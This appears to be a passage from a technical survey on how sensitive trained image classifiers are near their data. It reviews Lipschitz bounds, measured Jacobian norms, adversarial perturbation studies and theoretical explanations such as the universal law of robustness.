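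Khromov and Singh argue more generally that the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to the number of training steps, because the weights move a limited distance at each step. Their inequality limits the difference between the outputs for two images, but the part of this limit that grows with training does not shrink as the images get closer. The inequality therefore allows sharp changes between nearby images and does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

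Sung, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Step by Step*, limit how far the weights move by decaying the learning rate instead of stopping training early. They prove that fully connected networks trained this way with squared error are highly Lipschitz regular. In their experiments, networks trained at a constant rate were about as regular, so the decay may have contributed little.

Sensitivity tends to rise during unregularised training, so stopping early often leaves a less sensitive network, but the evidence on robustness is mixed. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the layers nearest the input develop representations robust to natural image corruptions early in training, then lose them as training converges. Holding those layers near their early state, or returning them to it, improved results across several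 architectures. This supports stopping the training of those layers sooner than the rest, whereas ordinary early stopping stops all layers at the same time.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports the opposite trend for adversarial perturbations. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and local complexity measures how dense these regions are near the data. Late in training, this density fell and adversarial robustness improved. In a small two-layer network, the density fell earlier with stronger weight decay. Stopping training before the drop would have missed the improvement in robustness. The experiments mainly use fully connected networks, so the effect may be weaker or absent in convolutional ones.

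The usual stopping rule cannot settle the matter for a particular network, because validation accuracy measures errors on unperturbed images.

### Comparison with the RKHS penalty

In the table, L is the Lipschitz constant, S the sum of squared weights, K the number of layers, s the width of a Gaussian kernel, η the learning rate and t the number of steps.

| Method | What it limits | Bound on L | Where the limit weakens or fails |
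|---|---|---|---|
| RKHS penalty, Gaussian kernel | Norm of the function | ‖f‖_H / s | The norm can be very large if the penalty weight is small |
| Weight decay, two-layer ReLU network | Variation norm | S/2 | Normalisation between the layers removes the link |
| Weight decay, K fully connected layers | Sum of squared weights | (S/K)^(K/2) | The bound can grow exponentially with depth, and faster still with convolutions |
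| Weight decay before batch normalisation | Effective learning rate | None | Rescaling the weights leaves the function unchanged |
| Dropout, linear regression | Squared weights, weighted by the size of their inputs | The ridge bound if inputs have equal mean squares | Faint or constantly black pixels can have large weights |
| Dropout, deep network | Average effect of deleting units at training images | None | The penalty ignores inactive units and how fast active ones change |
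| Early stopping, Gaussian kernel | Norm of the function | √(ηt) · ‖y‖ / s | The bound grows with training time |
| Early stopping, deep network | Number of training steps | None | The features change during training |

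## How sensitive trained networks are near their data

Weight decay, dropout and early stopping give no useful upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a deep convolutional network, so researchers have to measure how sensitive a trained network is. The result depends on which input changes they consider. Adding random noise shows how far the output moves under a typical change. An optimised search looks for the worst small change to one image. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst change at any input, including inputs that look nothing like photographs.

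For a small enough change, the Jacobian J at an image determines both the typical and the worst effect. If the image has d values and the change has length r and a random direction, the output typically moves by

r · ‖J‖_F / √d,

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The worst change of the same length moves it by r times the spectral norm of J. The margin is a single number, so its Jacobian has only one row and the two norms are equal. The worst change therefore affects the margin √d times as much as a typical one. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

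In the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted, an optimised change of length about 0.07 reduces the margin from 10.2 to 0, an average slope of about 146. If the margin is close to linear over that distance, random noise of the same length typically shifts it by only 0.18. Noise would have to be about 55 times as long to shift the margin by 10.2, with a standard deviation of about 18 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A viewer would see that noise as grain, whereas the optimised change averages a third of a step per pixel value. Neither calculation gives the network's Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper at some other input.

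### Optimised changes and random noise

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the network output that label. The search follows gradients and can miss a smaller change, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

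"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows randomly chosen photographs altered so that AlexNet classifies all of them as "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 per pixel.

Optimised changes were compared with noise only on handwritten digits, using fully connected networks. Three networks had test errors of 2.0% to 2.1%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the errors to 2.2% to 2.6%, while optimised changes of almost the same size, 0.058 to 0.062, raised them to 100%. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

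The optimised changes also had some effect on networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digits and tested one on images optimised against the other. Its error was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, its error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Networks with no training images in common therefore share some of the directions in which they are steep.

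Szegedy and colleagues conclude that deep networks don't satisfy the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods, which is that every image within some small distance of a training image receives the correct class with high probability. The noise results show that the assumption holds for nearly all directions and fails only for the worst ones. Kernel methods don't guarantee it either unless the RKHS norm is small, as the fits to closely spaced points with opposite labels showed.

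A network's scores are continuous, so any correctly classified image with a positive margin has a ball of positive radius around it in which the prediction stays correct, though the radius can be far smaller than any visible change. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" is therefore worded too strongly where it calls the learned functions "fairly discontinuous" and suggests that adversarial images may be dense, like the rational numbers, and so lie near virtually every test image.

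### Changes of a fifth of a pixel step

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) measured how the number of errors depends on the size of the change to the image for many ImageNet networks, including several ResNets and Inception models. Their main attack is a single-step method that computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign.

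The attack lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet network by 10 to 25 percentage points when ε was 0.2 of a step on the 255-step scale. An ordinary image file cannot store such a small change, because rounding to whole steps would remove it. Networks trained to resist larger perturbations did no better at this size than the best conventionally trained network.

When the size of the change, ε, was below 0.2, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to it, with fitted exponents between 0.9 and 1.1. This also counts against the comparison with the rational numbers, since dense errors would not become rare as the changes shrink.

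At these distances, the Jacobian at the original image is enough to predict when the network fails. If the margin between the top two scores is M and the attack reduces it at a rate g per unit of distance, the predicted class should change at a distance of about M/g. Cubuk and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual distance for every MNIST test image. The two agreed closely at short distances and less well at long ones. In more than 95% of successful attacks with ε below 50, the new class was the original runner-up, so this margin is the right quantity to track.

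### The steepest training image

Khromov and Singh bound the Lipschitz constant from below by the largest Jacobian norm at any training image and from above by the product of the layer gains. They also track the average Jacobian norm.

Another lower bound on the Lipschitz constant comes from dividing the distance between two training images' outputs by the distance between the images. In one small network late in training, the largest such ratio was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. The ratio gives a weaker bound because training images are far apart, and it averages any steep stretch between them over the whole distance.

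Both bounds grew during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 signals of 40 numbers each that stand for digits:

| Units in the hidden layer | Growth of the lower bound | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

Theories of very wide networks often assume that training hardly moves the network from its starting point. At this width, the slopes increase 40-fold during training, so their values at initialisation are still a poor guide to their values afterwards.

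Part of the growth may come from the scale of the scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the scores grow, so training enlarges the margins along with the slopes. But the bounds also grew under squared error, whose targets are fixed at 0 and 1, so larger scores cannot explain all of the growth.

Khromov and Singh made the same measurements on a larger convolutional network, ResNet-50, which they trained on ImageNet three times. They computed Jacobian norms at 200,000 training photographs. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between it and the lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm, reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The fitted trends imply that between epochs 60 and 90 the largest Jacobian norm grew about 1.2-fold and the product bound about 20-fold.

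The measurements used a subset of the photographs because each Jacobian is a matrix of 1,000 by 150,528 entries, and computing all 1.2 million Jacobians takes almost as much computation as training the network. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the measurements covered every photograph. The largest norm was about 279, while the largest in random subsets of 200,000 photographs averaged 249, so the maximum depends on a few unusual images. Norms for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 have a similar distribution, with moderate values at most images and a long tail of large ones.

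These figures also depend on how the software scales the pixels. For ImageNet networks, it usually subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides the result by about 0.225. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixel values is at most the network's constant for scaled inputs divided by the smallest divisor used for any colour channel. If the ResNet-18 norm of 279 is with respect to scaled inputs, as the ResNet-50 norms are, it becomes roughly 1,230 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

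### How much a lower bound can show

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at least as large as its Jacobian norm at any input. Khromov and Singh use several experiments to argue that the largest norm at the training images is also close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest norm over all inputs that resemble the data.

One experiment measured the Jacobian norms of ResNet-18 at pairwise averages of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs where those norms were largest. The norms at the averages tended to be larger than at ordinary photographs, but by a factor of less than two.

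Another study used a problem small enough to search thoroughly. It trained a network with two hidden layers on 45 points from three overlapping classes in the plane until the network classified all of them correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the 45 points and 144.2 at a million points spread over the whole square. Extending the search to a square twice as wide gave the same maximum of 144.2. The product bound was 389.1. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which run close to the training points because the classes overlap.

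They also measured Jacobian norms at adversarially perturbed images, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, and width here means the number of channels in the first layer:

| Width | Largest norm at training images | Largest norm at perturbed images | Largest average slope along a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
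| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

Perturbing the images changed the largest Jacobian norm by at most 6%. The last column shows that the steepness also persists over a distance, since the average slope along a whole perturbation reached about 80% of the largest norm at any training image. A large Jacobian norm alone would not show this, because the function could be steep only over a tiny step, and the output would then hardly change over a longer distance.

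None of these experiments searched for the input where the Jacobian norm is largest. The adversarial attack looks for errors, which need not occur there. The averages of 1,000 photographs lie in a flat subspace of at most 999 dimensions, while the full image space has 150,528. The two-dimensional example is reassuring only because its million points are spaced about 0.01 apart. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two values per dimension would need about 10⁹²⁵ points.

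The evidence makes it plausible that the lower bound describes sensitivity around ordinary images to within a small factor. The true Lipschitz constant of ResNet-50 could still lie anywhere in the 40 orders of magnitude between the bounds. The evidence also can't support a certificate, which needs an upper bound.

### Width and label noise

The table also shows that sensitivity rises and then falls as the network gets wider. Khromov and Singh found this pattern in several architectures and datasets. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, the lower bound, the upper bound and the average norm all peaked near the width at which the network has as many weights as training images, 50,000. The test loss also peaked there, a pattern known as double descent.

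The usual explanation is that a network with barely enough weights to fit every training image can do so in few ways, and its output may have to change sharply between images. A larger network can fit the same images in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. Khromov and Singh add a partial argument for the link with test loss. They bound how much a network's predictions vary between training runs by a quantity that grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant. This is only an upper bound, so a large constant need not cause a large test loss. In extremely wide fully connected networks, the product bound began to rise again, which is an exception to the pattern.

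Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At a given width, the largest Jacobian norm first rose with the share of shuffled labels and then fell. As long as the network can memorise the wrong labels, it needs steeper slopes to separate similar images. Past a certain share, it can no longer fit them all and learns a flatter function. When the labels have nothing to do with the images, a small network does best by giving every image nearly the same output, so its Lipschitz constant is close to zero.

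A small Jacobian norm can therefore mean either that a network has fitted its data smoothly or that it has failed to fit the data. Wider networks could memorise more wrong labels before the norm fell, and the widest ones fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

### Vision transformers

Standard attention layers have no finite gain over unbounded inputs, so for transformers Khromov and Singh could compute only the lower bound and the average. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the lower bound first rose and then fell as width increased, as it did in convolutional networks.

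*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a new upper bound on the Jacobian norm of an attention layer. In its experiments with vision transformers, the local Lipschitz constant depended strongly on how the layer distributed its attention weights over the tokens. A training penalty that controls this distribution significantly lowered the local Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The distribution changes with the input, so a transformer's sensitivity at one image may be a poor guide to its sensitivity at another.

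### Distances between classes

A network might be steep because the data leave it no choice. If a cat and a dog differed by only a few steps per pixel, any function that separated them would have to change quickly in between. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this by finding, for each training image, the closest training image with a different label. They used the maximum norm:

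| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual size of attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In every dataset, images from different classes are more than twice the usual attack size apart, so an attacker who moves two of them towards each other cannot make them identical.

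Yang and colleagues then construct a function that exploits the gap. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the smallest value. Moving x by a distance t changes each distance by at most t, so each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For a member of class y, the value for y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. If the image moves by less than r, its own value stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction does not change. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27 steps out of 255, more than three times the usual attack size.

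The distances between classes therefore do not force a network to be steep at these images. But the construction gives a robust classifier only for images whose classes are already known. A new photograph of a dog may be closer to a training image of another class than to any training image of a dog, even if it is at least 0.22 away from every training image of another class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that also work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

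Yang and colleagues also measured how steep trained networks are. For each test image, they searched within the attack radius for the change with the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios over the images. The table includes networks trained on perturbed images and with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output under perturbation, with a stronger penalty in the last row:

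| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Under attack | Local constant | Restricted ImageNet accuracy | Under attack | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
| Perturbed images | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| TRADES, weak | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
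| TRADES, strong | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

Ordinary training produced networks with by far the largest local Lipschitz constants, and these networks were also the least robust. Among the other training methods, a smaller local constant did not reliably mean better robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and the weak version of TRADES led to almost the same local constant, but TRADES was twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, weak TRADES had more than twice the local constant of the gradient penalty and was still more robust. The local constant is therefore a poor guide to robustness unless the margin is also known.

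Dropout had little effect on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, lowering its local Lipschitz constant from 426 to 384 and leaving accuracy under attack at zero. It raised the constant of the network trained on perturbed images from 26.2 to 31.6.

These constants are not comparable with the Jacobian norms of Khromov and Singh. Yang and colleagues measure output changes by the sum of their absolute values and input changes by the maximum norm. With ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, a ratio of 426 in these norms could correspond to a Euclidean ratio anywhere from 2.4 to 426.

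### Flat probabilities and steep scores

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) report that networks are much more stable near their training data than elsewhere. This seems hard to reconcile with adversarial perturbations that work on almost every image. They trained a 20-layer fully connected network on MNIST 128 times and measured the average Jacobian norm along closed paths through the input space. Some paths passed through three training digits and others through random locations. The norm dropped sharply wherever a path came close to a training digit and stayed roughly constant along the random paths. It was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class.

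Unlike the earlier measures, theirs uses the Frobenius norm, which describes the effect of a typical random change instead of the worst one. It also applies to the class probabilities after softmax instead of the scores. Softmax has a gain of at most ½. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves this limit for a family of norms and checks it on the attention scores of three vision transformers. Where the network is confident, softmax shrinks changes much more than the limit implies.

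With two classes, the probability p of the winning class depends only on the margin M, and its gradient is

∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇M.

At a margin of 10.2, p(1 − p) is about 0.000037. If we ignore all classes except the top two and assume that the margin of the ResNet-56 falls steadily at its average rate of 146 per unit of distance, the slope of the probability at the original image is only 0.005, which looks almost perfectly stable. At a distance of 0.07 from the image, the two classes are tied, p(1 − p) is ¼, and the slope of the probability is 36, although the slope of the margin has not changed.

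Novak and colleagues derive a similar relation between confidence and the Jacobian norm, and their data are consistent with it. The norm at some misclassified images was many orders of magnitude smaller than at correctly classified ones, because the network was confident in its wrong answers. The drop in the norm near training digits could therefore come partly or mainly from confidence.

Novak and colleagues also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along the same paths, which avoids this problem because the count does not involve softmax. Switches were also rarer near the training digits. The network is therefore closer to linear there, although it could still be steep.

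Across thousands of fully connected networks that had fitted their training images perfectly, those whose probabilities had a smaller average Jacobian norm at test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training with correct labels instead of random ones, with shifted and flipped copies of the images, or with small batches lowered both the norm and the gap. Jacobians of the scores predicted test accuracy less well.

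Trained networks are smooth near their data in the sense that matters for average accuracy. A typical small change to an image hardly changes the scores, and the probabilities are nearly flat at images the network classifies confidently. In the worst direction, however, an ordinary network's scores can change so fast that a fraction of a pixel step overturns a confident prediction.

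## Why training produces steep directions

Ordinary training rewards a network for labeling the training images correctly and does not penalize steep slopes. This explains how steep directions can remain after training, but not why almost every image has one. Researchers have attributed their prevalence to the number of pixels, the random initial weights, the fitting of noisy labels, and faint image patterns that do predict the label. Most of these explanations apply to any network, convolutional or not.

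### Many small changes in a nearly linear model

Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue the opposite, that networks are too linear. Take a linear score w · x over d pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

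ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|w_d| = ε · m · d.

If the signs of the changes are random instead and the weights are equal in size, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically ε · m · √d. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the aligned change moves the score by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the random one moves it by 0.002. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the changes in score are 5.9 and 0.015.

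The score itself may also grow with d, so this sum does not prove that a classifier is vulnerable. Suppose one class consists of uniform images with value 0.25 and the other of uniform images with value 0.75. With equal weights, the two scores differ by 0.5 · m · d, and an adversary has to move every pixel by 0.25 whatever the size of the image. But if the weights have no particular relation to the image, the score is typically about 0.5 · m · √d for pixel values around 0.5, and an aligned change cancels it when ε reaches 0.5/√d. That is 2.3 steps for a CIFAR-10 image and a third of a step for the larger one. Vulnerability therefore depends on how closely the weights follow large, visible differences between the classes.

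Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with the single-step attack, which treats the network's loss as linear around the image. A linear classifier's error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attack changed each pixel by 0.25. A network of maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of digits under the same attack. Training with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel hardly helped, with an error of 86.2%, but a larger network trained on attacked images had an error of 17.9%. Both results are consistent with the sum, since random changes almost never line up with the weights.

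Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can keep its scores constant around each training image and still give different images different scores.

### Random directions and the worst one

The previous section used the Jacobian to derive a factor of √d between the worst change and a typical one. The same factor follows from geometry if the decision boundary near an image is flat. If the boundary is at a distance r, a change at an angle θ to the shortest path reaches it after a distance of r / |cos θ|. For a random direction, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d, so this distance is about r√d.

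In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard prove this and extend it to an adversary who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one, so an adversary confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long. On LeNet and two VGG networks, the measured distances were within 10% of this formula on average, for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues also changed a network's prediction using a non-random subspace, with a faint overlay made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

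Curvature can make the formula inaccurate because a random direction travels far sideways before reaching the boundary. Over a sideways distance of √d · r, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about d · r² / (2R). For R = d · r / 2, this equals r, the distance from the image to the boundary. With this curvature, a typical random direction reaches the boundary after 62% of the expected distance if the boundary bends towards the image, and may miss it altogether if it bends away. In the extreme case of an image at the centre of a ball-shaped class region of radius r, the boundary is equally far away in every direction, and the ratio is 1.

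The proof requires R to be at least about 5 · r · d/m. For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.1, this minimum is more than 1,500 for a single random direction and about 50 for a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions. The longest distance between any two images is 55. The measurements suggest that real boundaries are flat enough for the formula to work, but Fawzi and colleagues examined curvature only in two-dimensional slices.

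Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, finds the same √d scaling for those two kinds of noise and confirms it on deep networks. If the boundary is flat, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel value also has a standard deviation of σ along the shortest path to the boundary. If this noise changes the prediction 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33σ away. With σ = 0.1, or 25 steps, the noise is plainly visible, but a classifier that keeps its prediction 99% of the time has a boundary only 0.23 away, about the length of a one-step change to every value.

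The ratio does not explain why r is small in the first place.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation based on how much of image space each class occupies. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until a network was at least 90% confident of a chosen class, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

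Part of the correlation between high dimension and short distance may come from the method. The search begins with noise that already fills every dimension, so if a class region lies close by, the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise and the region appears high-dimensional. A simplified model that treats the class region as an ellipsoid also does not fully explain the short distances. In this model, a random image is about 7 from a region of full dimension and 22 from a low-dimensional one, but changing every value by eight steps moves an image only 1.7.

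*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that adversarial examples depend on input dimension. But having more pixels is not enough to make a classifier more vulnerable. Replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of copies quadruples the input dimension, yet a classifier that averages each block and then applies the original classifier withstands the same change per pixel as the original.

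### Networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights, and a series of theorems shows that small changes already flip the output of such networks. The reason is easiest to see in a ReLU network without biases. Doubling its input doubles its output, which implies that

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

wherever the gradient exists. If the network is close to linear around x, the sign of f changes at a distance of about |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, which by this identity is ‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. With random weights the gradient points in a random direction, so the cosine is about 1/√d and the distance about ‖x‖/√d.

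The hard part is proving that the network is close to linear over that distance, and the assumptions about width and depth are there to make this possible. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) required every layer to be narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered two-layer networks whose width grows less than exponentially with d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Montanari and Wu later removed the width condition.

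The restriction on depth is harder to remove. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes almost the same value for every input, which rules out small perturbations that change the output.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth, with no upper limit on width. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduces the perturbation distance to that known for fully connected networks and shows that one gradient step finds the perturbation. Its proof requires a smooth activation instead of ReLU, and the number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer.

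Both results require the number of input channels to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, and Daniely's guaranteed distance shrinks only as channels are added. A colour photograph has three channels, and the first layer usually turns them into about 64. The theorems therefore describe layers deep inside a network better than the layer that receives the image.

For an image with pixel values around 0.5, the distance ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5, up to a constant factor. The trained ResNet-56 described earlier failed at a distance of 0.07. If the constant is close to 1, changing each pixel by a couple of steps is enough to reach the boundary of a network with random weights, and training brought the boundary several times closer. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in the sense of their proof.

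Steep directions can also come from random initial weights that survive training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that trained networks of this kind have adversarial examples when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In a fully connected first layer, each gradient step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training images. A pixel that is black in every image therefore keeps its random weights, unless weight decay shrinks them, and an adversary can change the network's output by altering that pixel. Convolution largely removes this cause from the first layer, because a 3 by 3 colour filter has only 27 weights and the patches of real photographs vary in all 27 directions.

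### Fitting noisy labels

A network that fits wrong or random labels has to change its output between images that may be alike. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turn this into a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Let a model with p parameters fit n examples in d dimensions. If its average squared error on the training data is clearly below the noise level, then with high probability

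L ≥ C · √(nd / p),

where C depends on the noise and on logarithmic factors. The law rests on three assumptions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of a limited number of groups that do.

Isoperimetry means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on nearly all inputs:

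P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−d · t² / (2cL²)).

Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, as do Gaussian vectors scaled to a length of about 1.

The proof starts with one fixed function f and random labels of +1 and −1. The average of f is always at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f comes near that label with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. Roughly half of the n images have that label, so the chance that f fits them all is about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln N is at least nd/L². A model with p parameters of limited size and precision can represent roughly e^p different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

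For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so √(nd/p) is 12.4 for a model with a million parameters and falls to 1 only at 154 million. These figures apply to inputs of length 1. If pixel values typically lie 0.25 from their mean, a length of 1 corresponds to 13.9 in pixel units, and the slope of 12.4 becomes 0.9. At that slope, a score of 1 reaches zero at a distance of 1.1. The ResNet-56 could withstand only about a sixteenth of that distance, so trained networks are much steeper than the law's minimum.

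*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with explicit proved constants, which weaken it further. They include a division by 512, which reduces the 12.4 to 0.024 before the logarithmic factor reduces it again. The bound is also weaker when labels are mostly clean. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, the noise variance is about 0.04, and the bound is five times lower even for a network that fits the labels exactly. The law is best read as describing how sensitivity scales with data and model size.

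Bubeck and Sellke apply their result to real data in what they call a highly speculative discussion, replacing the number of pixels with a guess at the images' effective dimension. For MNIST, they estimate that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In published experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to 3 million. For ImageNet, their estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

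Other authors have since relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law for other input distributions, and *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) covers a wider family of losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that classifiers also need on the order of nd parameters to combine low training error with stability.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Such a network bends along one hyperplane per neuron. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can change by at most 2L at each bend, however large the weights are. With n training examples and m neurons, the lower bound on L is of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer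 networks with unbounded weights can violate the law, so this approach cannot extend to all deep networks.

### Why more parameters are not enough

Under the law, a smooth fit requires many parameters, but a large network will not necessarily be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters by placing one bump of moderate slope on each training image, but training is not guaranteed to find such a function.

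*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) studies two-layer networks in regimes where training is equivalent to kernel regression, including the neural tangent kernel. If the network is infinitely wide and the number of dimensions d is at least about the number of examples n, any kernel regression solution that memorises noisy labels has a root-mean-square gradient of order √n or more. By contrast, the law of robustness alone would allow a slope of zero, because the network has infinitely many parameters. For the neural tangent kernel with k neurons, where k and d are of similar size, the lower bound is of order √(n/k). If training adjusts only the output weights of such finite networks, the bound remains of order √n.

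A linear model shows where √n comes from. Suppose 10,000 training images have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, with labels of +1 and −1. The shortest weight vector that fits the labels is the sum of the images, each multiplied by its label. Its length is √10,000 = 100, which is the model's slope at every input. Every memorised label adds to the gradient everywhere, whereas a bump affects the function only near its own image.

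Dohmatob prefers the average gradient because a huge Lipschitz constant may come from a region too small to matter in practice. But Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average gradient if its steep parts are confined to tiny neighbourhoods of the training images, where an average would miss them. Which measure is more informative depends on where the trained network is steep, and the measurements described earlier found steep worst directions at ordinary images. They also found that sensitivity falls with width only past a certain point, as one would expect if more capacity makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee it.

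Label noise can't be the only cause of fragility, because networks trained on nearly clean labels are still fragile. Stopping before the training error drops below the noise level would keep the law from applying, but the other causes would remain.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Steep directions may also be useful for classification. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values equals 0.05 times the label, +1 or −1, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel predicts the label correctly 52% of the time. The sum of all pixels does so 99.7% of the time, and no classifier can do better, however much data it has. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, reverses the average signal and reduces the sum's accuracy to 0.3%. The sum is accurate because it adds up many small aligned effects, and it is sensitive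 to the shift for the same reason, as in the linearity argument.

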